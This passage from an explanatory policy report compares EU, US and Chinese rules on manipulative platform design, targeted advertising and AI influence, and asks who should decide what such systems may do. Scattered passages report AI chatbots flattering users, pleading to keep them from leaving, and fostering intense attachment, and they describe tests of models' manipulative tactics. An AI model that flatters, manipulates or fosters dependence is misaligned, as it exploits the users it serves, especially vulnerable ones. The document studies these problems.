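The code's definition of manipulation fits election propaganda better than bad advice to one lonely person. A model that flatters its users can still distort how millions of them see their own quarrels, but it is unclear whether that counts as "strategic" distortion if nobody planned it. The code is also voluntary. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, though both remain bound by the AI Act.

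### Rules for platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has four rules that bear directly on influence:

- Platforms may not design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort their ability to choose freely (Article 25).
- They may not show advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation (Article 26(3)).
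- They may not show advertisements based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors (Article 28(2)).
- The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling (Article 38).

Unlike the AI Act's bans, the two advertising rules don't require a regulator to prove that an advertisement manipulated or harmed anyone. The regulator only has to prove that the platform used prohibited data or targeted someone it wasn't allowed to target. Consent is not a defence. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, confirm that the ban on using sensitive data applies even where a company could otherwise process the data lawfully.

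The same guidelines say that platforms should present profiled and unprofiled feeds equally, without nudging users towards the profiled one. While a user has the unprofiled feed on, the platform should stop collecting data to profile her. This protects her from further tailoring, but she would keep following any accounts that the profiled feed had led her to.

Article 25 covers only platforms, so it doesn't apply to an airline's or a newspaper's own website. It also excludes practices that consumer and data protection law already cover.

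### Enforcement against addictive design

In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, partly for deceiving users by letting anyone buy the blue tick that they took as proof of identity. The cases on addictive design have gone more slowly. The Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised feed in February 2026, and similar ones against Instagram and Facebook in July, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026). A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can contest, and a final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

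On 6 November 2026 the European Commission challenged TikTok's ranking system itself. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. The Commission alleges that TikTok failed to assess this risk properly and to reduce it, as Articles 34 and 35 require of very large platforms.

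Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. The investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, to show that repetition alone could cause harm. They also found that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want to see rather than on how long they watch.

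TikTok has a remedy called dispersion, in which its models try to avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that could become harmful through repetition. But Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found a mismatch between this remedy and the evidence in TikTok's risk report, which rated the remaining risk as medium partly because of how many rule-breaking videos the company had removed. Dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, so the number of removals can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video in a row about self-hatred.

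The duty to assess risks suits machine-learning systems because their designers may not foresee the worst effects. It also lets a company decide first what counts as a risk and how to measure it.

The European Commission has applied the same duty to advertising. On 3 December 2026 it accused Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risk from scam advertisements, some with AI-generated endorsements from public figures. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests that Meta check who its advertisers are and make it easier for users to report large numbers of scams.

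### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would reach well beyond platforms. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 with a regulation that applies directly in all member states. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change or reject the proposal. If it entered into force, companies would then have 12 months to prepare.

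Article 10 would ban any trader from running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles that of the Digital Services Act, but the ban would cover every business that sells to consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes this as closing a gap the earlier law deliberately left.

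An annex to the proposal would ban certain *dark patterns* in all circumstances. These are interface designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the annex lists ten, including false claims of low stock, add-ons that the seller has ticked in advance, and nagging pop-ups. With a blacklist, regulators don't have to prove each time that a practice was unfair. Designers can invent tricks that are not on the list, so the proposal would let the Commission add to it without a new law.

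Article 12 would extend the two advertising rules to traders outside the platforms. Like platforms, these traders could not aim profiled advertisements at people they knew with reasonable certainty to be minors, or use sensitive data to target anyone. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which Article 12 omits.

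CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, was among the groups that had opposed such rules. It argued that protecting people by categories such as age or health would duplicate existing safeguards. The argument is fair for health but doesn't apply to debt, exhaustion or grief, which are not categories of sensitive data.

Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to harm someone the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be a minor or vulnerable. Under Article 5(3), vulnerability can come from a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The proposal might not protect the traveller whose father was dying, because her misfortune did not impair her judgement.

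"Reasonable certainty" narrows both articles. Companies wouldn't have to collect more data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. Suppose a company's model rates each of 1,000 users as 80% likely to be under 18. If 80% falls short of reasonable certainty, the company may target all of them, although about 800 are minors. A lower threshold would protect more children, but companies would also treat more adults as children and have a reason to check everyone's age.

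### An off switch for adults

Article 17 would require companies to let people turn off features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. The proposal would also treat continued use of a service as a commercial decision, so a company could break consumer law by keeping people scrolling even if they never bought anything.

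The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and people's experience, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the decision leaves people to defend themselves against designs that companies test and profit from. A company could also point to its off switch as a defence when a feature is manipulative enough to break Article 10.

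*Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports the Commission's reply. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said that many adults like such features, for example streaks that keep them exercising or learning a language. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, predicted another "stupid cookie banner".

Both sides have some evidence. The smartphone experiment described earlier suggests that an off switch can help people who know they have a problem and find the control easily. But the researchers wanted people to notice the control, while a platform has an interest in people overlooking it.

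The EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal from September 2026, would give children stronger protection. It would ban addictive features for children outright and stop platforms from choosing what children see based on engagement alone. Officials told Martin that the engagement rule came directly from the TikTok investigation.

In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Digital Fairness Act. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) links these fines to a separate enforcement reform, which legislators must also approve.

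### The United States

American federal law bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The law works best against practices that cost people money. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the Federal Trade Commission's claims that it had signed people up for Prime without clear consent and made cancelling hard.

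In 2024, New York and California passed laws requiring a parent's consent before a platform gives a child a feed based on the child's data. Companies argue that such laws violate the First Amendment's protection of speech because ranking posts is a kind of editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated feeds that apply a platform's own content standards as protected expression, but it left open whether feeds that respond solely to users' behavior are also protected. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand for the time being but blocked a rule on hiding like counts.

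A platform that demotes insults because it wants civil discussion has a stronger claim to be an editor than one that ranks posts by how likely people are to click on them. Most feeds do some of both. X, for example, combines predicted replies with penalties it chooses itself.

Two juries ruled against social media companies in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a young woman said that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay had kept her hooked since childhood and damaged her mental health. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children, and imposed $375 million in penalties.

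The Los Angeles case was a test for thousands of similar lawsuits. The lawyers suing the companies had to get around the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so they challenged the design of the apps rather than the posts. The companies replied that nobody would scroll endlessly through a feed with nothing interesting in it, so the design can't have caused harm apart from the content. That is a serious objection, and a jury's verdict doesn't settle it for other courts. The feed experiments give some support to the lawyers' distinction between design and content, because they show that two rankings of the same posts can have different effects.

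Lawsuits over chatbots differ because the company's own software produces the words. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot, took his own life. The defendants argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive a chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge declined to treat that output as protected speech at that early stage and let most of the case continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on whether the output was protected. The parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT before his suicide. OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and said he had misused the product.

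States have also begun to regulate companion chatbots directly. A California law in force since January 2026 requires their makers to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, makers must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to software and should take a break.

American law on targeted advertising has developed mainly through discrimination claims. In *Liapes v. Facebook*, a California appeals court allowed a claim that Facebook had illegally kept advertisements from people because of their age. MediaPost's *Ad Industry Backs Google In Fight Over Age-Based Targeting* (2026) reports that two people over 60 have brought a similar suit against Google and that advertising groups oppose the suit. An article in Techdirt's *targeted advertising* series objects that advertisements are speech and that Section 230 should protect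 the platforms that carry them. Someone who is shown a harmful advertisement because she is vulnerable would need a different argument from these plaintiffs, who complain about advertisements they weren't shown.

### China

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require services to let users switch off personalised recommendations. They also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, or that set unreasonably different prices based on customers' habits. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, the main internet regulator, published draft rules for humanlike chatbots. The draft required providers to watch for signs of emotional dependence and to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also barred companion chatbots from stopping users from leaving. These rules address influence more directly than most Western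 ones, but they limit companies' power over users without limiting the state's, since the regulator also requires algorithms to promote officially approved values.

### One loan advertisement under each regime

Suppose that software infers from an adult's browsing that she is in distress, and a social media platform shows her an advertisement for a loan. The legal answer depends on what kind of distress it is and what the loan costs. Three versions bring out the differences:

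| | She can't pay her bills, and the loan is ruinous | She is depressed, and the loan is ruinous | She is grieving, and the loan is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Probably banned | Possibly banned | Allowed |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26(3) | Allowed | Banned | Probably allowed |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 12, if the advertisement appears outside a platform | Allowed | Banned | Probably allowed |
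| US federal law | Arguable | Arguable | Probably allowed |
| China's algorithm rules | Arguable, with an off switch | Arguable, with an off switch | Allowed, with an off switch |

The first version closely resembles the AI Act guidelines' example of predatory lending. If she is deep in debt, she is in a specific economic situation, and a ruinous loan is a significant financial harm. A regulator would still have to show that the targeting materially distorted her behaviour. The lender could argue that she needed money and would have borrowed it elsewhere anyway.

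Depression changes the answer under the Digital Services Act, because information about someone's health is sensitive data. This is true whether or not the loan harms her, and even if she has told no one that she is depressed. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if they reveal a protected fact indirectly, and *Explaining special category data* (Rijo, 2026) describes how ordinary advertising signals can do this. Under the AI Act, her depression might count as a disability if it is severe and long-lasting. Otherwise, a regulator would have to prove that the advertisement itself used a manipulative technique.

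Money trouble isn't sensitive data, so Article 26(3) doesn't protect the woman who can't pay her bills. Article 12 of the Digital Fairness Act wouldn't protect her on other websites either. The broader ban in the impact assessment might have.

She could still rely on the general rules against aggressive selling, which the proposal would carry over from the 2005 directive. They cover a trader who exploits a misfortune grave enough to impair someone's judgement. But the trader has to know about the misfortune and use undue influence, and a single advertisement that she can scroll past puts little pressure on her. Member states may keep stricter national rules on financial services, so the result could differ between countries.

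In the United States, it is also hard to call the injury unavoidable, because she can scroll past. A federal consumer finance law may suit her case better, because it bans abusive practices, including taking unreasonable advantage of someone's inability to protect their interests when choosing a financial product. Her lawyers would have to show that distress made her unable to protect her interests. The lender could invoke the First Amendment, but it protects commercial advertising less than other speech and doesn't protect misleading advertisements at all.

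In China, she could turn off personalised recommendations if she realised they were the problem. The ban on algorithms that cause excessive spending might cover the ruinous loan, depending on whether the regulator treats borrowing as spending.

All of these answers assume that someone can find out why she saw the advertisement. But an auction like the one described earlier can pick her out without anyone at the platform or the lender knowing that she is vulnerable, and she sees only a loan offer.

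## Who should decide

Users, companies, regulators, courts, researchers and ordinary citizens each have some claim to decide what such systems may do, but each lacks something that another has. For example, a woman who sees a loan offer can't judge it well because she doesn't know what the system inferred about her. The platform could find out, but it earns money from the advertisement.

### Users

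People differ, and they usually know their own lives better than an official does. A daily streak helps one person learn Spanish and makes another anxious. If each of them can switch it off, nobody has to decide what is good for both. The same argument supports letting people choose their recommendation algorithm. Bluesky, a small social network, lets people pick from feeds that other users have built.

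User controls let people decide only if people use them and they work as described. How many people use them depends heavily on how a company asks. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du (2020) studied AdChoices, an American scheme that lets people opt out of targeted advertising by clicking a small icon on an advertisement. Users who had opted out accounted for only 0.23% of the advertisements shown. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. A year later the analytics firm Flurry estimated that only about a quarter of users worldwide had agreed, though other firms' figures were higher. Users had to look for the AdChoices icon, whereas Apple put the question in front of them. Low use of a control therefore doesn't show that people are happy without it.

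Companies can also design consent requests to get the answer they want. In a small experiment on cookie banners, Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020) found that removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. By that standard, some of the consent companies rely on is worth little.

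Many controls work badly even for people who find them. Mozilla tested YouTube's in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), using a browser extension that 22,722 volunteers installed. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, compared with a group whose feedback the extension didn't send to YouTube. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. A company that wanted users to decide could presumably build a more effective "not interested" button.

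Domínguez de Olazábal, of European Digital Rights, objects more broadly that the EU's proposed off switches leave people to defend themselves. She adds that vulnerability comes and goes with exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble, so people may need the switch most when they are least likely to use it. In the European Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. People who answer consultations are not typical of the public, and this figure excludes those who opposed any action.

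Even perfect user controls would not be enough when a feed influences an election. A user can accept the feed's effect on her own evening, but she can't consent for everyone else who has to live with the result.

### Companies

Companies can act before a product reaches anyone. They see the reward, the training data and the logs, and they can change a model in a day, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Trusting them to decide means assuming that they will act on this information even when it costs them money.

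AI companies state their intentions in published rules. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. It also acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the document. In ChatGPT, personalisation may not override the more important rules. OpenAI encourages other companies that build on its models to adopt that principle but doesn't require it.

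Anthropic has a constitution describing the character it wants Claude to have. Under it, Claude should not flatter people, or encourage them to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. Someone who leans on Claude for emotional support should get it, along with signs that Claude cares about their having other support. This is similar to judging Tom's betting by what he would want under better conditions, and it has the same difficulty, since somebody has to guess what the person would want. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, notes that the constitution makes Anthropic's own "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority.

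Safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. Google runs early tests to see how close a model is to this threshold. If a model reaches it, an internal body must judge the remaining risk acceptable before outsiders can use the model.

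Google calls this threshold exploratory. It covers only people who misuse a model to cause large-scale harm, so it wouldn't apply to a company's own app that uses pleas to keep a user from leaving. The framework also has lower thresholds for significant but less severe harm, but none is for manipulation.

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. Persuasion had been one of four risks tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in 2023. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limited tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

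One critic told Fortune (2025) that the decision made him wonder whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An AI safety researcher outside the company thought it reasonable, because persuasion is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical weapon and is hard to test before release. The difficulty of testing is now a weaker reason, because Akbulut and colleagues have published the materials from their experiments with Gemini 3 Pro so that others can run the same tests. But their results varied so much between countries and subjects that a company could still reasonably doubt whether one set of tests would predict what happens after release.

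Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's list, at least on paper. In May 2026 the company published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it says explains how it meets Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, the same four as in the EU's code of practice. It describes levels of danger for the other three but none for manipulation. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk, and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The older framework remains in force. OpenAI applied it to a new model in *Path to Astra* in September 2026, although the company had announced in August that it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

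OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks when the choice was its own, and listed it again in a document written to comply with the law. It can reply that it only moved its work on persuasion elsewhere. Still, this sequence is what one would expect if companies do less about a risk when nobody requires them to address it.

The obvious objection to company control is the conflict of interest. OpenAI's safety group makes recommendations, but the leadership that makes the final decision is also responsible for revenue. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the 2026 version, similarly criticizes "internal judgment with limited external accountability". Competition makes this worse. Google may count a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to release its own model, on the grounds that one more such model adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements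 if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce this and to stay more protective than the competitor. Each policy is sensible for one company, but if every company followed the least careful one, all of their standards would fall.

### Regulators and legislatures

A law can stop that slide because it binds every competitor at once. Voters can also remove legislators, which gives legislators a claim to decide that no company has. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, a statement from Europe's main consumer federation, argues that legislators must draw clear red lines when websites exploit people's weaknesses. It cites a 2022 European Commission study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps in the EU. A site counts toward that figure whether it has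 one pushy pop-up or a subscription that users can't cancel, so the figure shows that leaving the matter to companies hasn't kept dark patterns rare, but it doesn't measure how much damage they do.

Laws change slowly, and the EU, which passed its main law on unfair selling in 2005, proposed a replacement only in 2026. Businesses also lobby over the details. The Commission decided against requiring addictive features to be off by default, partly because this would disrupt business models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that was a fair judgement about costs or a sign of how well companies put their case.

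Many people worry more about governments' power over speech. An official who can declare a feed manipulative could use that power against a feed that favours the opposition. China's rules on algorithms protect people from companies but preserve the state's own influence over them. The danger is smaller when a rule concerns design. A ban on fake countdown timers gives a government almost no say over what people read, whereas a power to punish "distorted" political information gives it a great deal.

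The Digital Fairness Act would make the Commission responsible for keeping a blacklist of forbidden designs up to date. The EU usually handles such updates through a *delegated act*, in which the Commission changes the less essential parts of a law, and the European Parliament or the national governments can block the change or take the power back. The AI Act, by contrast, requires the Commission to consider every year whether its list of bans needs changing, but allows only legislators to change it.

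The quicker method suits a list of pop-ups better than a list of forbidden uses of AI. But the Commission could also impose fines under the Digital Fairness Act in large cross-border cases, so the same body might write a new offence and then punish companies for it. Requiring the Commission to publish its evidence for each addition, and to give companies notice before it takes effect, would limit that power without a twenty-year wait.

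### Courts

Courts can hear from people a regulator has overlooked. Cass Sunstein's 2025 book *Manipulation* proposes a right against manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he works out what that right would mean for artificial intelligence, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and "sludge", his word for deliberate obstacles such as a tedious cancellation process.

In an earlier article, "Manipulation as Theft", Sunstein proposed that the law begin by banning particular practices, because a general right against manipulation could be too vague and too broad. He argued that some manipulators are in effect thieves, who take people's money by trickery instead of force. The law can forbid that without first finding what every case of manipulation has in common, which so many definitions have failed to do. A subscription that renews in secret counts as manipulation on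 almost any account, so a judge can condemn it without deciding whether advertisers manipulated Zaire by showing her baby products. Sunstein also thinks that the moral rule against manipulation applies to officials as much as to companies.

An approximate definition of manipulation is enough if the clear cases matter most, which is plausible for hidden fees. But many of the hardest cases in machine learning, such as a flattering assistant or a feed that slowly changes someone's tastes, lie near the boundary. If judges extended a general right to these cases one at a time, companies would learn what was forbidden only after doing it, and cautious ones might remove features that people value.

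A court can also rule only if someone brings a case. If a platform changes how people vote, those people don't know it. A claimant who does come forward may settle, as Megan Garcia did with Character.AI and Google, and then no higher court rules on the question.

### Auditors and researchers

All of these bodies need to know what the systems do, and outsiders can find out some of it themselves. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against the rules that companies had published for them, using a language model to judge whether each answer followed the relevant rule. In the main comparison, each model judged its own answers against its own company's rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's but scored lower on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation.

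A model may fail to detect its own mistakes, so a high score is weak evidence that it follows its company's rules. A low score is more informative, because it means the model rated its own answers as breaking those rules. Newer models have replaced the two tested here, and anyone with access to the newer ones can repeat the test.

Outsiders can't see real conversations, though, or the reward that a company used in training. The study that found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude was possible because two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic. The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram depended on Meta in the same way. Michael Wagner, the independent observer the project appointed, judged the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission". In 2024 another group of researchers pointed out that Meta had temporarily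 changed its ranking during part of the study to show less untrustworthy news. The ordinary ranked feed may therefore have looked better in the comparison than it usually was.

Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let researchers apply for the largest platforms' internal data to study risks to society, so they don't have to rely on a company's goodwill. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides whether the researchers qualify. For many American companies, that country is Ireland. The platform can object on grounds such as trade secrets. The European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Most companion apps are too small to be covered by these rules.

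The same law requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has some reason to be lenient.

### Citizens' panels

Researchers can measure how a chatbot influences people, but they have no special authority to say how much influence is acceptable. On a citizens' panel, ordinary people chosen to resemble the wider population get information and time to consider that question before they answer it. Supporters assume that people reach better-considered views this way than in an ordinary opinion poll.

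Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a public deliberation on AI chatbots in October 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered the same questionnaire before and after reading briefing material, discussing proposals online in small groups and questioning experts. By the end, majorities thought it was acceptable for chatbots to be humanlike, and to use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it.

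That is a reasonable compromise between banning companions and leaving them alone. But it assumes that disclosure protects people, and the evidence for this is mixed. Telling people that an advertisement was written for their personality barely reduced its effect, while exposing a chatbot's harmful aim reduced its influence a great deal. A panel that had seen those results might have asked for more than a notice.

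Meta also chose the subject and was free to ignore the answer. Anthropic went further that year and trained an experimental model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. Those principles overlapped with the company's own by about half. Anthropic still writes the constitution Claude follows today.

### Dividing the decision

Benn and Lazar distinguish two kinds of complaint, which suggests one way to divide decisions between courts and legislatures. Courts suit complaints that belong to a particular person and are valid whether or not anyone else agrees, such as that of someone whom a chatbot has tricked out of her savings. But nobody has a personal claim to one particular distribution of power or knowledge across society, so complaints about that distribution suit a legislature. Benn and Lazar conclude that a society has to decide such matters together, and that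 a "moral vanguard" can't do it on everyone's behalf.

Many disputes also mix questions of fact with questions of value. One example is whether streaks should be on by default. Suppose 70 of every 100 users like streaks and 30 would be better off without them. If streaks are on by default and a tenth of the 30 switch them off, 27 people keep a feature that is bad for them. If streaks are off by default and half of the 70 switch them on, 35 people miss a feature they would enjoy. Turning streaks off by default is better only if an unwanted streak is at least 1.3 times as bad as a missed one (35 ÷ 27).

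A platform could measure how many people change the setting by giving two random groups different defaults, and a regulator could make it publish the result. The 1.3 is a judgement about how much one group's enjoyment should count against another group's compulsion, so no experiment will produce it. A parliament has a better claim to make that judgement than the company that profits from streaks or the researchers who ran the test.

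| Question | Fact or value? | Who is best placed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does a companion's plea keep people talking after they wanted to stop? | Fact | Researchers with access to the company's data |
| Does a new model mislead or pressure people in tests? | Fact | The company, with auditors it doesn't choose |
| How much compulsion is too much for a default setting? | Value | A legislature, perhaps after hearing from a citizens' panel |
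| Does a new design trick belong on the blacklist? | Both | A regulator, with a legislature able to overrule it |
| Did this product injure this person, and who should pay? | Both | A court |
| Do I want an affectionate companion? | Value | The user |

Even the factual questions involve some value judgments. Whoever tests a model must choose what to measure, and Google DeepMind's chatbots looked very different when judged by their manipulative tactics than when judged by how many people changed their minds. If the company makes that choice alone, it can influence the verdict before a regulator or court has seen any evidence. Auditors could reduce this problem by reporting both measures.
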